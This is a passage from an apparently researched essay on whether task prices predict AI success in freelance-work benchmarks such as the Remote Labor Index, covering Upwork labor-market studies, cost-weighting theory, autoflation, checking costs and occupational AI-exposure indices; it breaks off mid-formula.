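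The choice of tasks could be a bigger problem, because favoring tasks that are hard for AI can hide a real link between price and difficulty. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of the projects. APEX-Agents used language models to help make its tasks harder. Suppose an AI system solves 60 of 100 cheap tasks and 20 of 100 expensive ones, and the designers throw out every task it solves. The system then fails all the remaining tasks, 40 cheap and 80 expensive, so price appears to make no difference. Testing a newer system might reveal part of the link, but only among tasks that the older one could not do.

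The way a benchmark's tasks are selected can also make the link between price and AI success look stronger than it is. If designers choose expensive tasks that are long and complicated and cheap tasks that are quick and simple, the benchmark will show a link that may be weaker among ordinary jobs. Jobs on Upwork also include expensive tasks that are quick for a specialist and cheap tasks that are tedious.

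Estimated prices cause a different problem because they reflect only the information used to estimate them. In *Can AI Freelancers Compete?*, a statistical model predicted each task's price from its five main skill tags. Two tasks with the same tags get the same predicted price, even if one takes an hour and the other a week, although the researchers capped some prices at the client's original maximum budget. Comparing AI success with these prices would mostly show how success varies between kinds of work, and would reveal little about whether it differs between cheap and expensive jobs of the same kind.

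The paper also reports a total value of roughly $1.6 million for that benchmark's 1,115 tasks, but at its stated average price of about $306, they would be worth about $341,000. This discrepancy makes Claude 3.5 Haiku's reported earnings of $1.52 million an unreliable guide to whether it did better on cheap or expensive tasks.

### A regression that would settle the question

The best test would use individual projects with prices that clients actually paid, all graded in the same way. For a single AI system, it could fit the equation

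log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log(price),

where p is the chance of success. If b is negative, the system fails more often on expensive projects. If b is close to zero, price does not predict success.

Adding a separate term for each kind of work would show whether price predicts success among similar jobs, such as two animations, while omitting these terms would show whether it predicts success across the whole market. The sign of b could be negative in one version and positive in the other, as it would be for the spreadsheet and music jobs in the earlier example.

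A third version would add the logarithm of the hours, to test whether price helps predict AI difficulty once hours are accounted for. Price and hours are closely correlated, but some projects are expensive for their length. Among the ten public projects in the Remote Labor Index, the most expensive is the interior design of an apartment, which took 22 hours. A set of product animations for earbuds took 60 hours and cost less, so the interior designer earned at least 2.7 times as much per hour. If AI fails more often on projects like the apartment than on equally long but cheaper ones, the skill and risk reflected in the price may be a sign of difficulty for AI.

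The benchmarks' papers don't report this regression. Mazeika and colleagues report dollars earned, Yi and colleagues report success by category, and Zhou and colleagues report price-weighted scores. The Center for AI Safety has compared Fable 5's success rate with project hours and could repeat the analysis with prices from the same records.

About 228 projects in the index have prices. By a rough calculation, that is probably enough to detect a strong effect on Fable 5's success rate, such as a halving each time the price rises tenfold, for example from 16% on $200 projects to 8% on $2,000 ones. A much weaker trend could easily go unnoticed. Testing for a trend among similar projects would be harder, because the index's 23 categories have only about ten projects each.

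SWE-Lancer is better suited to testing whether price predicts AI success within one kind of work. It has many more tasks, real payouts and automated grading, and OpenAI has released part of it, so outside researchers could check whether AI fails more often on expensive software tasks. They should analyze the coding and management tasks separately, because a model that picks at random among four proposals in a management task will be right a quarter of the time, whatever the price.

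Zhou and colleagues released all of OfficeVal's tasks, price labels and grading programs, so anyone can run the regression on them too. They could start by checking whether the weak link between price and score still holds among the tasks with real price signals.

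## How prices change once AI can do the work

Some of the prices in such a regression would be out of date. Suppose a shop owner paid a translator $50 in 2021 to put a product page into Spanish. Today the owner might get an acceptable version from a chatbot for a few cents and never post the job. The $50 is still an accurate record of the 2021 price, but it is no longer a good guide to what anyone would pay now.

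Newer prices have a different problem because AI has already affected them. Suppose two kinds of job each cost $100 in 2021. AI later becomes able to do only one of them, and competition from AI cuts the price of that kind to $40. In a regression on the new prices, AI would appear to fail more often on expensive work. But the lower price would be a result of AI's success, and nobody could have used the original prices to predict which kind of job AI would be able to do.

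### Clients who stop hiring

The simplest effect is that clients do some of the work themselves. *Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) compared job posts on a large freelancing platform before and after the release of ChatGPT. Within eight months, posts for writing and coding jobs that are easy to automate had fallen by 21% relative to posts for jobs that need more manual skills. It also found a 17% fall in posts linked to the arrival of AI image generators.

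Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted job posts into 116 skill groups. Total demand rose after ChatGPT's release, but only in the groups that AI complements or does not affect.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Upwork staff, provides more recent data. Content writing's share of ChatGPT use in early 2025 was about three times its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. Over those two years, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. Video and animation account for a much smaller share of ChatGPT use, and posts for that work grew by about a third relative to the market.

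Of the 63 kinds of work in the study, 43 fit this pattern and 20 did not. Six gained share on Upwork even though people used ChatGPT for them relatively often. The ChatGPT data come only from individual consumer accounts, so they probably miss a lot of the AI use inside companies.

Early evidence suggests that the amount of freelance work fell before prices did. Prices should follow, because freelancers compete harder when clients post fewer jobs. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) tracked about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers who offered writing, editing and proofreading got 2% fewer jobs a month than those in less affected occupations, and their monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. Designers and illustrators saw almost the same declines after image generators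 were released.

Among writers who got at least one job in a month, the number of jobs fell by 4.7% and income by 5.1%, so average pay per job hardly changed. The income figure is imprecise, and the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 12% to a rise of 2%. Including months without work makes pay per job appear to have fallen by about 3%, because the study used a scale similar to a logarithm, on which such a month counts as a much bigger drop in earnings than in jobs.

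### The jobs that remain

The average price of human work can rise or fall as clients switch to AI, even if the price of each job stays the same. Suppose a platform has six product descriptions to translate at $50 each and four contracts at $300 each, for an average of $150. If clients start using AI for the descriptions, the average for the remaining work doubles to $300. If they use AI for the contracts instead, perhaps because the wording is standardized, the average falls to $50.

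Demirci and colleagues' data suggest that the cheaper jobs disappeared first. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, client budgets for the automatable jobs rose by 5.7% after ChatGPT's release, and the number of skills each post required rose by 2.2%. The average budget could have risen by 5.7% without any client raising a budget, if 21% of the jobs disappeared and those jobs were about a fifth cheaper than the original average.

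The remaining jobs also drew 8.6% more applications each. Stanton and Thomas's results suggest that this should have lowered bids only slightly.

Other evidence suggests that small jobs have been affected most. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarizes research that found demand fell most sharply for short-term jobs that AI can replace. The Chinese technology outlet Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork's managers told investors AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. It also reports that the number of entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the market as a whole.

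This matters for AI benchmarks because many of their tasks are small jobs. More than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, for example, are in the price range that Upwork's managers described. If researchers rebuilt the index from new jobs, many of the simple, cheap ones might be missing. The average price would be higher, and AI would probably complete a smaller share of the projects. This would happen because clients had stopped paying people for the work AI does well, but a reader comparing the two versions could easily conclude that AI does worse on expensive work.

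AI has also created jobs whose prices probably understate how hard they are for AI. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, describes growing demand for people to fix poor AI output. Freelancers complain that clients offer too little for this work. A client with a finished-looking draft may expect the rest to be quick, even though the job exists because AI failed at it. These complaints don't measure pay, but if they are typical, cleanup jobs are priced low despite being hard for AI.

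### Freelancers who work faster

Freelancers use AI too, and what happens to the price then depends on who gets the benefit of the time they save. In the checkout example, the freelancer spends eight hours on the repair and three on communication. Suppose AI tools cut the eight hours to four:

| Outcome | Task price | Freelancer's hourly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $200 | $15 |
| Competition forces the freelancer to pass on the savings | $133 | $15 |
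| The freelancer charges the same fixed price | $200 | About $24 |
| The client asks for enough extra work to fill the 11 hours | $200 | $15 |

(All four rows assume the same $15 risk charge and 10% platform fee.)

In the second row, the task price falls but the hourly rate doesn't change. In the third, the hourly rate rises sharply while the task price stays the same, so someone studying only one of these measures would miss the change in one of the rows. In both rows, the repair is just as hard as before for an AI system working alone. In the last row, neither the price nor the rate changes, but the client gets more for the money and the job may have become harder for AI.

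Hourly contracts divide the savings differently. If the rate stays at $15, the client automatically benefits from faster work, and the freelancer has to ask for a higher rate to share in the savings. Some do, including an experienced marketing consultant mentioned by Huxiu who used AI to double the number of clients and raised the hourly rate by 20%.

Faster production also means that a larger part of the price pays for briefing and revisions, which benchmarks with complete instructions leave out. Communication took three of the freelancer's 11 hours (27%) before AI and takes three of seven (43%) afterward. Even if the old price was a fair guide to the work involved in the repair, the new one is likely to be a worse guide.

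### Smaller differences between freelancers

AI may help weaker freelancers more than stronger ones. If a mediocre copywriter can use a chatbot to produce work close to an expert's, clients have less reason to pay the expert's rate. The expert's price should then fall, but the mediocre copywriter might be able to charge more, so the average price could move either way.

Hui and colleagues found that strong past performance did not protect freelancers from losing work, and some of their results suggest that the best freelancers lost the most. High-quality freelancers generally charged more per job and did not lower their prices much after AI tools arrived. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, by the same researchers, suggests that clients saw less value in paying extra for a good reputation. But the researchers could not observe who was using AI, and the best freelancers may simply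 have been doing different jobs.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, tested over a much longer period whether clients now care less about who does the work. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. All had started at least one contract in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released in November.

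The researchers divided the information about each freelancer into four groups. Three are signs of human capital, meaning a person's skills, education and experience:

- self-presentation, such as the profile's title, description and skill tags
- credentials, such as degrees, previous jobs and portfolio
- reputation, such as ratings, badges and clients' comments.

The fourth group is price, the hourly rate on the freelancer's profile. A language model turned the text into numbers, and a statistical model used all four groups to predict how many contracts each freelancer would get each quarter.

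Siddiq and Zhang measured how much each of the four groups of information contributed by fitting the model with all 16 combinations of them. A group's contribution for one freelancer, called its Shapley value, is the average change in that freelancer's predicted demand when the group is added to the model. A freelancer's four Shapley values add up to the difference between that freelancer's predicted demand and the average.

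The next step was a difference-in-differences comparison, which checks whether something changed more in affected groups than in unaffected ones. For each group of information, the researchers fitted

contribution = a + b × exposure + c × after + d × (exposure × after),

where "after" is 1 from the last quarter of 2022 onward and 0 before. Exposure is based on the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time without loss of quality. The researchers scaled it to run from 0, for audio production, to 1, for translation. The coefficient d is the extra change in the most exposed work compared with unexposed work.

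After ChatGPT's release, the combined contribution of the three human-capital groups fell by about 7.8% in the most exposed work, relative to unexposed work. The contribution of price rose by about 1.1%. Both changes grew over time, reaching a 10.1% fall and a 1.8% rise in the last four quarters. Demand fell by 7.0% over the whole period.

Much of the 7.8% may reflect the fall in demand. Siddiq and Zhang note that the contributions add up to predicted demand, so some of them have to fall when demand does. Profile text also shows what kind of work a freelancer does much more clearly than an hourly rate does. If clients wanted fewer translators of every quality, the model would associate translators' profiles with fewer contracts, and the contribution of the text would fall. That could happen even if clients still cared as much as ever about how good a translator is.

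Two further tests address this more directly by comparing freelancers with each other. The first splits them in half by how strongly their human-capital signals had predicted demand before ChatGPT. Demand for the stronger half relative to the weaker half fell 6.2% more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work. The second splits them by hourly rate. Demand for the more expensive half relative to the cheaper half fell 3.2% more in exposed work. That difference could be chance, but over the last four quarters it was a clearer 7.9%.

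The researchers also checked how often they would get such results if exposure made no difference. They shuffled the exposure scores at random among 102 kinds of work 2,000 times, repeating the analysis each time. For the last four quarters, 17% of trials showed at least as large a change for human capital and 12% did for price, so neither result is convincing by itself. Only 0.5% of trials showed both. On balance, the tests support the idea that clients in exposed work now care more about price and less about credentials, but the size of the shift is uncertain.

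The profiles come from a single snapshot in March 2026, which is an important limitation. Siddiq and Zhang could reconstruct each freelancer's reputation at earlier dates, but not the description, credentials or hourly rate that a client saw in 2021. Freelancers who had closed their accounts by March 2026 are missing. If AI drove many of them away, the study may not represent the people AI affected most.

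Because the study has only one snapshot of rates, it also cannot show whether freelancers changed them. A freelancer's rate in the snapshot was closely correlated (0.85) with their hourly earnings before ChatGPT, so it is a reasonable guide to who was expensive and who was cheap. But clients can change the average price just by choosing different people. If half of a platform's translation work goes to people who charge $20 an hour and half to people who charge $40, the average is $30. If the cheaper group's share rises to 70%, the average falls to $26, even though every translator charges the same as before.

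### Larger budgets for larger jobs

Prices can also change because clients ask for more. Chin and colleagues compared AI-related posts on Upwork with other posts. They counted a post as AI-related if it asked for AI skills, required AI tools or involved improving AI output. These were the differences:

| | Before adjustment | Same kind of work and same month |
|---|---|---|
| Budget on fixed-price posts | About 70% higher | About 52% higher |
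| Hourly rate on hourly posts | About 9% higher | About 1.5% higher |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days of hourly contracts | Not used here | About 41% higher |

The hourly contracts suggest that the 52% mostly reflects more hours of work, not a large premium for AI skills. Clients offered almost the same hourly rate for AI-related work as for similar work without AI, but they bought many more hours. A rate 1.5% higher and 41% more hours would make the total cost about 43% higher, which is most of the 52%.

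For example, suppose a web development job takes 40 hours at $25 an hour and costs $1,000. A similar job that includes a chatbot takes 56 hours at the same rate and costs $1,400. The second budget is 40% higher because the job has a larger scope, but each hour of work could be just as easy. The extra hours don't necessarily make the job harder for AI either, since longer projects in the Remote Labor Index were no harder.

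The comparison is indirect because the budgets and the hours come from different contracts. Fixed-price budgets are what clients offered, which may differ from what they paid. The hours cover only contracts on which a freelancer logged time, and only the first 90 days. Chin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused any of the differences. For instance, clients who want AI-related work may be larger companies with bigger projects.

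The extra hours do not come from many more tasks, since AI-related posts contained an average of 3.35 distinct tasks and other posts 3.19. But AI-related posts combined tasks in more unusual ways. Pairs of tasks that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI made up 8.4% of the pairs in these posts, compared with 2.4% in others. Chin and colleagues suggest that clients may be trying more alternatives and refining the results further because AI has made each attempt cheaper.

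One type of job can have a higher budget than others even while its budget is falling. Huxiu reports that the number of generative AI and creative production contracts on Upwork rose by 90% in the year to early 2026, while their average value fell by 13%. Growing competition could explain the fall, but so could many small new jobs. As with the 52%, we can't tell from the price alone whether the work became easier or harder.

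### Which part of the job AI takes over

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that when AI does part of a job and a person does the rest, pay depends on whether the remaining tasks require more or less expertise than the automated ones.

They treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks that one person has to do. People who can do the expert tasks can also do the simple ones, but the reverse is not true. If a machine takes over the simple tasks, workers spend their time on the expert ones. Fewer people qualify for the new mix of work, so wages rise and employment falls. If the machine takes over the expert tasks, many more people can do what is left, so wages fall and employment rises.

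Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost mainly simple tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problems that require specialized knowledge. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting, stocking and weighing. These are Autor and Thompson's estimates for the United States, with pay adjusted for inflation:

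| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Typical hourly pay, 1980 | Typical hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

In 1980, inventory clerks earned slightly more than accounting clerks. By 2018, accounting clerks earned 46% more, although computers had automated a large part of both jobs.

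To test the argument more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and linked them to pay and employment in 303 occupations. They measured expertise by vocabulary, assuming that expert tasks involve uncommon words specific to a field. In occupations that lost simple tasks, pay tended to rise and employment to fall. The opposite tended to happen in occupations that lost expert tasks. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks could also have fallen because faster clerks met all the demand for their work.

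Taxi drivers once needed detailed knowledge of local streets, until satellite navigation made it unnecessary. Thompson told MIT Sloan that this lowered wages but led to many more drivers.

Two translators who both use AI for first drafts could see their pay move in opposite directions. One translates contracts and now spends the day checking whether each clause has the same legal effect in both languages. Few people can do that, so the hourly rate may rise. The other translates product descriptions and now mostly pastes text into a template, which almost anyone can do, so the rate may fall. AI could be equally good at drafting both kinds of text, and pay would still differ because of the work that remains for each translator.

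The argument is weaker for freelance work than for ordinary employment, because clients on a platform can split a job more easily. The client with the contract could use AI to draft the translation, pay a bilingual lawyer for an hour to check it, and hire someone cheaper to format the document. The lawyer's hourly fee and a small payment for formatting would then replace the translator's price.

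## How to measure automation that matters economically

Researchers can use a task's price to predict whether AI will be able to do it, or to weight the task when they add up the work AI has already done. Even a price that is useless for prediction can be a good weight, because it is the most a client could save.

But prices are good weights for only some kinds of change, and a dollar total overstates the savings if it leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking the output.

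### Why economists weight by cost

Suppose a company spends $1,000 a week, including $200 on drawing. If drawing becomes 1% cheaper, the company saves $2 a week, or 0.2% of its costs. The saving is the same whether the $200 pays for two drawings or fifty, and no matter how hard they are to make.

Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, extends this reasoning to a whole economy. If each industry i becomes gᵢ percent more productive, total output rises by about

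s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … percent,

where sᵢ is the industry's sales divided by GDP. Companies will also use more of whatever has become cheaper, but the extra gain from this is negligible when the change is small, because they were already close to the best mix.

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) applies a version of the theorem to tasks. The gain in productivity is the share of tasks that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on them. For example, if AI cuts costs by 15% on tasks that account for 5% of all costs, productivity rises by 0.75%. Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years. The estimate relied on studies of older models, so both the share of tasks and the savings could be larger now.

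The theorem also assumes that prices reflect costs, which is only roughly true of freelance work. Freelancers in Stanton and Thomas's data charged 28% more than their costs on average. If AI replaces a $128 job that cost the freelancer $100 in time and lost opportunities, the client saves up to $128. But $28 of that is profit the freelancer loses, so the economy as a whole gains at most $100.

### When cost shares mislead

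Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) extend it to larger ones in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*. The effect of a larger change also depends on how industries supply each other and how easily buyers can substitute one thing for another.

Economists measure this ease with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which buyers shift toward something when its relative price falls by 1%. If drawing makes up 20% of the company's costs and becomes k times as productive, a standard formula for the company's new output per dollar, relative to the old, is

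(0.2 × k^(σ−1) + 0.8)^(1/(σ−1)).

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes k^0.2. The table shows how much output per dollar rises:

| The company's options | σ | Drawing becomes 1% more productive | Drawing becomes 10 times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs drawing and other work in fixed proportions | 0 | 0.2% | 22% |
| It always spends 20% of its budget on drawing | 1 | 0.2% | 58% |
| It can easily use drawing in place of other work | 2 | 0.2% | 180% |

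For the 1% improvement, the cost share correctly predicts the gain in every row. For the tenfold improvement, the same 20% share is consistent with a gain of 22% or 180%. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements, so the company can't make much use of more drawing without more of everything else. With fixed proportions, even free drawing would raise output per dollar by only 25%.

Cost shares can also hide a bottleneck. Suppose a client pays $950 for floor plans and pictures of a renovated apartment, and $50 for someone to visit and measure the rooms. If AI can do all the drawing, it has automated 95% of the job by value. But if local surveyors can measure only 1,000 apartments a week, clients can't get plans for more than that, however cheap drawing becomes. Clients will bid up the surveyors' fee, and the old price of $50 will greatly understate what a measurement is worth.

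*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) restates the economist Pascual Restrepo's formal definition of a bottleneck. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task does too, or when one more unit of it becomes ever more valuable. The paper assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks. Benchmarks of remote work exclude physical tasks, such as measuring rooms, so they can't be used to detect these bottlenecks.

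### Different totals from the same projects

The Remote Labor Index has three measures of how much work AI can complete. Let Pᵢ be the price of the human's work on project i, and let sᵢ be 1 if an AI agent completes the project and 0 if it doesn't. The automation rate is the average of sᵢ. Dollars earned is the sum of sᵢPᵢ, and the dollar-weighted rate is that sum divided by the total price of all projects.

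Mazeika and colleagues call the last measure autoflation. Like a consumer price index, it tracks the cost of a fixed bundle, in this case the projects in the index:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(Pᵢ, Cᵢ) / Σ Pᵢ.

Cᵢ is the cost of the cheapest AI agent that completed project i, or infinite if every agent failed. Autoflation is therefore the percentage a client would save by using the cheapest successful method, human or AI, for each project.

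Scale Labs' leaderboard page *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* has a variant called cost savings, which averages the percentage saved on each project and counts a failure as no saving. An 80% saving on a $100 project therefore affects the average as much as an 80% saving on a $9,100 project, although the first saves $80 and the second saves $7,280.

Suppose a client has nine projects priced at $100 and one at $9,100, for a total of $10,000. An AI agent attempts all ten at $20 each and completes the nine small ones. Checking each result costs the client another $30.

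| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Automation rate | 90% |
| Cost savings, averaged across projects | 72% |
| Dollar-weighted rate | 9% |
| Autoflation | 7.2% |
| Net saving after all AI and checking costs | 4% |

The client avoids $900 in freelancers' fees but spends $200 on AI and $300 on checking, for a net saving of $400. Autoflation is higher because it counts the AI cost of the nine successes but not the $20 for the failed attempt or the $300 for checking.

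If AI and checking together cost $90 per attempt instead of $50, the client would save nothing, even with an automation rate of 90%. If the cost stayed at $50 and the agent completed only the $9,100 project, the automation rate would be 10%, but the client would save $8,600, or 86%.

A client who knew that the agent would fail at the large project could skip that attempt and save another $50, so good predictions of AI difficulty are worth money. A prediction based on price would have been right here only by luck.

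The calculation slightly understates the saving from AI, because clients check people's work too. If checking a freelancer's delivery costs $10, hiring people for everything costs $10,100. Trying AI first costs $9,610, including a check of the freelancer's work on the large project, so the saving rises to $490, or 4.9%.

### Picking the winner afterward

Autoflation uses the cost of the cheapest agent that succeeded, which is identified only after the results are known. Suppose three agents attempt a $100 project. The first costs $2 and fails, the second costs $3 and fails, and the third costs $5 and succeeds. Autoflation counts only the $5, but a client who tried the agents in that order would pay $10 and check three deliverables.

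Autoflation can also rise just because researchers test more agents. If each agent independently has a 10% chance of completing a project, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65%. Chance also affects results in practice. TestingCatalog reports a Scale Labs finding that models attempting the same task three times are two to three times more likely to succeed once than every time.

Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every AI deliverable that evaluators had passed, because one mistaken pass can raise autoflation. The recheck doesn't show whether the same agent would succeed again.

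The human prices in the formula are fixed as well. If competition from AI has cut the going rate for a $100 project to $60, a $5 AI deliverable now saves the client $55, but autoflation is still calculated using a saving of $95.

### What an attempt costs

Leaving failed attempts out of the cost of AI work made little difference in 2025. The average AI deliverable in the Remote Labor Index cost $2.34, so ten failures would have cost about $23, compared with a median project price of $200.

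The Center for AI Safety's 2026 budgets were much larger, at $50 per project and $150 for Fable 5. The $150 budget is three-quarters of the median project price. If Fable 5 had used its full budget on each of the 240 projects, it would have cost $36,000 for 38 successes, or about $950 per success. The average project costs $633, so a client who tried Fable 5 on every project might have spent more on AI than the completed work was worth.

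However, the Center set these budgets as upper limits, high enough that most projects would finish without reaching them. If the agent spent an average of $40 per project, each success would cost about $250. So whether the best agent saved money across the whole index depends on its average spending, which is not in the Center's update. A client could also save money by using the agent only for the kinds of work it does well.

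*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of research on the costs of AI agents, points out that using a cheaper model can raise total spending if its runs need more rework. If checking each attempt costs $30, an agent that costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time costs $175 per success, while one that costs $20 per attempt and succeeds 50% of the time costs $100 per success.

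### What checking costs

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the cost of producing work with AI and the cost of verifying it as separate obstacles to automation. In its model, verification costs more when the expert's time is valuable and when it takes a long time to find out whether the work was good. A structural calculation can be expensive to verify for both reasons, even if AI produces it for a few cents.

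GDPval provides one of the better estimates of the time and money needed to check AI work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts took an average of 109 minutes to review an AI deliverable, at a cost of $86. Doing the task themselves took the experts an average of 404 minutes, so reviewing took 27% as long.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses these figures to work out how much time GPT-5 could save. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, which makes it roughly 90 times as fast as the expert. But an expert who reviews every draft needs at least 4.5 + 109 = 113.5 minutes, so the whole process is at most 3.56 times as fast. Reviewers preferred GPT-5's work to the human expert's 39% of the time. If the expert has to redo the other 61% from scratch, the average time is

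4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which is only 1.12 times as fast. The true figure depends on how easily an expert can repair a weak draft.

Better models raise the lower limit on the speedup but hardly affect the upper one. GPT-5.2 Pro won outright on 60% of GDPval's tasks, which raises the lower limit to about 1.5 if it works as fast as GPT-5. Even a model that finished instantly could not make the process more than 3.7 times as fast unless reviewing also became faster. These calculations assume that reviewers catch every error, but the damage from errors they miss can change the break-even point between AI and a freelancer.

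The 11.4-minute checks in the Remote Labor Index were much cheaper. Each deliverable got two or three checks, and three would cost about $13 at the index's average pay of $22 an hour. But the evaluators had a professional's finished work to compare against and could stop as soon as they found a critical flaw. A client who hasn't hired a professional has nothing to compare against, and good work takes longer to check because the client has to look at all of it. Mazeika and colleagues expect checks to take longer as AI work improves.

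Automated checking would be cheaper, but the Center for AI Safety's automated judge passed far too many projects. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, or 43 of 240, while human evaluators accepted 15. A client who trusted the judge would have accepted at least 28 unacceptable projects. The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it can help researchers compare models. But estimates of dollars earned based on its judgments would be much too high.

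Companies can also sell AI work with human checking included. *Tendem* (Toloka Team, 2025) compares such a service with freelancers hired on Upwork for the same 94 tasks:

| | Tendem | Upwork freelancers |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost per task | $32 | $50 |
| Average cost per task | $69.20 | $48 |
| Results rated good | 74.5% | 53.2% |
| Average cost per good result | About $93 | About $90 |

The last row is the average cost divided by the share of good results. The median task cost 36% less with Tendem, but all 94 tasks together cost about $6,500 with Tendem and $4,500 on Upwork, because a few difficult tasks needed a lot of expert time. Tendem produced more good results, so the cost of each was about the same. Toloka, which runs Tendem, did the study itself and used only one reviewer per task. Tendem's figures also cover only labor and AI use, while the Upwork figures are the prices a client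 paid.

### What a good measure would report

A benchmark should publish success rates for each kind of work. A client who needs an animation learns little from an average that includes spreadsheets, and separate rates let other researchers adjust the results to a different mix of work. If rₖ is the share of value that AI completes in category k, and Wₖ is that category's share of market spending, the estimated share for the whole market is the sum of Wₖrₖ.

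Suppose AI completes 10% of animation by value and 60% of data work. In a benchmark where animation makes up 80% of the value and data work the rest, AI completes 20% of the total. In a market where animation makes up only 30% of spending and data work the rest, it would complete 45%. Reweighting the benchmark to match market spending can't make up for categories the benchmark leaves out, such as content writing, which the Remote Labor Index excludes.

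Within each category, results by number of projects, by price and by human hours are all useful. Results by number show how often a client can expect AI to succeed, results by price show how much spending is at stake, and results by hours show how much human work AI could replace. The three can differ widely, as they did for the client with ten projects.

Costs should cover every attempt, including failures, and any extra checking and repairs. Some recent measures include some of these costs. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists the cost of a run beside the score, such as $7.09 per coding task for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses GDPval's method to value AI work that is at least as good as an expert's, and compares that value with the cost of running the AI system. Its running times include failed and unfinished runs.

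METR (2026) proposes the "expenditure horizon", a measure that doesn't need a price for each task. It is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI, counting labor, computing and model fees. METR illustrates it with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. The measure suits work that keeps improving as someone spends more on it, but is harder to apply to something like a logo, which the client either accepts or rejects.

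Every result also needs a margin of error. The newest Remote Labor Index scores from Scale Labs are 21.25% for Opus 5.5 and 20.83% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference of one project out of 240. The leaderboard gives no confidence interval. If we treat the projects as a random sample of similar work, a 95% interval for Opus 5.5 would run from about 16% to 27%.

A dollar-weighted rate is much less certain than the automation rate, because a few expensive projects dominate it. By a rough calculation from the spread of prices in the index, it is about as uncertain as a success rate based on 20 to 30 equally priced projects. For a model that completes about a fifth of the work, the margin of error would be around 15 percentage points either way, compared with 5 for the automation rate. The $22,500 project alone can move the dollar-weighted rate by 16 points, so a benchmark should report the rate with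 and without it. Testing AI on more large projects, and reducing the weight of each one to match, would narrow the margin far more than adding the same number of small ones.

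## What wages do inside AI exposure indices

A benchmark can weight projects by price because a client paid for each one. Most work has no such price, since an employer pays a bookkeeper a salary rather than a fee for each invoice. To estimate how much of an economy's work AI could affect, researchers use an exposure index, which scores how much of each occupation's work AI could do or speed up. They then need wage data to express that estimate in dollars.

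### Scoring an occupation by its tasks

The dominant index comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). It starts from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. Human raters and an early version of GPT-4 judged whether a language model would let a person finish a task in half the time or less, at the same quality. They chose between three main answers:

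- E0: no
- E1: yes, with a chatbot alone
- E2: yes, but only with additional software built around the model.

The main score, β, counts E1 as 1, E2 as 0.5 and E0 as 0. An occupation's score is the weighted average over its tasks, and tasks that O\*NET calls core count twice as much as supplemental ones. For an invented bookkeeper with four tasks, the calculation looks like this:

| Task | Weight | Answer | β | Weight × β |
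|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write monthly summaries (core) | 2 | E1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reconcile accounts (core) | 2 | E2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Draft payment reminders (supplemental) | 1 | E1 | 1 | 1 |
| Collect paper receipts (supplemental) | 1 | E0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4 and the weights to 6, so the bookkeeper's exposure is 4/6, or 0.67. The raters judged how much time a person would save with AI's help and didn't test a model on the tasks, so this score doesn't mean that AI can do 67% of the job. A task can be fully exposed even if AI usually gets it wrong on its own.

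The scores depend heavily on judgment. GPT-4 and the human raters gave the same answer for about 66% of tasks, and the human raters knew language models well but mostly had no experience of the occupations. The weight of 0.5 for E2 tasks is also a choice. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) varied this weight and counted the US workers in occupations with a score above 0.5. They found 36.2 million workers with the usual weight, 5.5 million with a weight of 0, and 74.1 million with a weight of 1.

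### Scoring an occupation by its abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, start from abilities instead of tasks. O\*NET describes every occupation as a mix of 52 abilities, such as written comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. A crowdsourced survey rated how closely each ability is related to each of ten AI applications, such as translation and image recognition. The exposure of ability j is

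Aⱼ = Σ αᵢxᵢⱼ,

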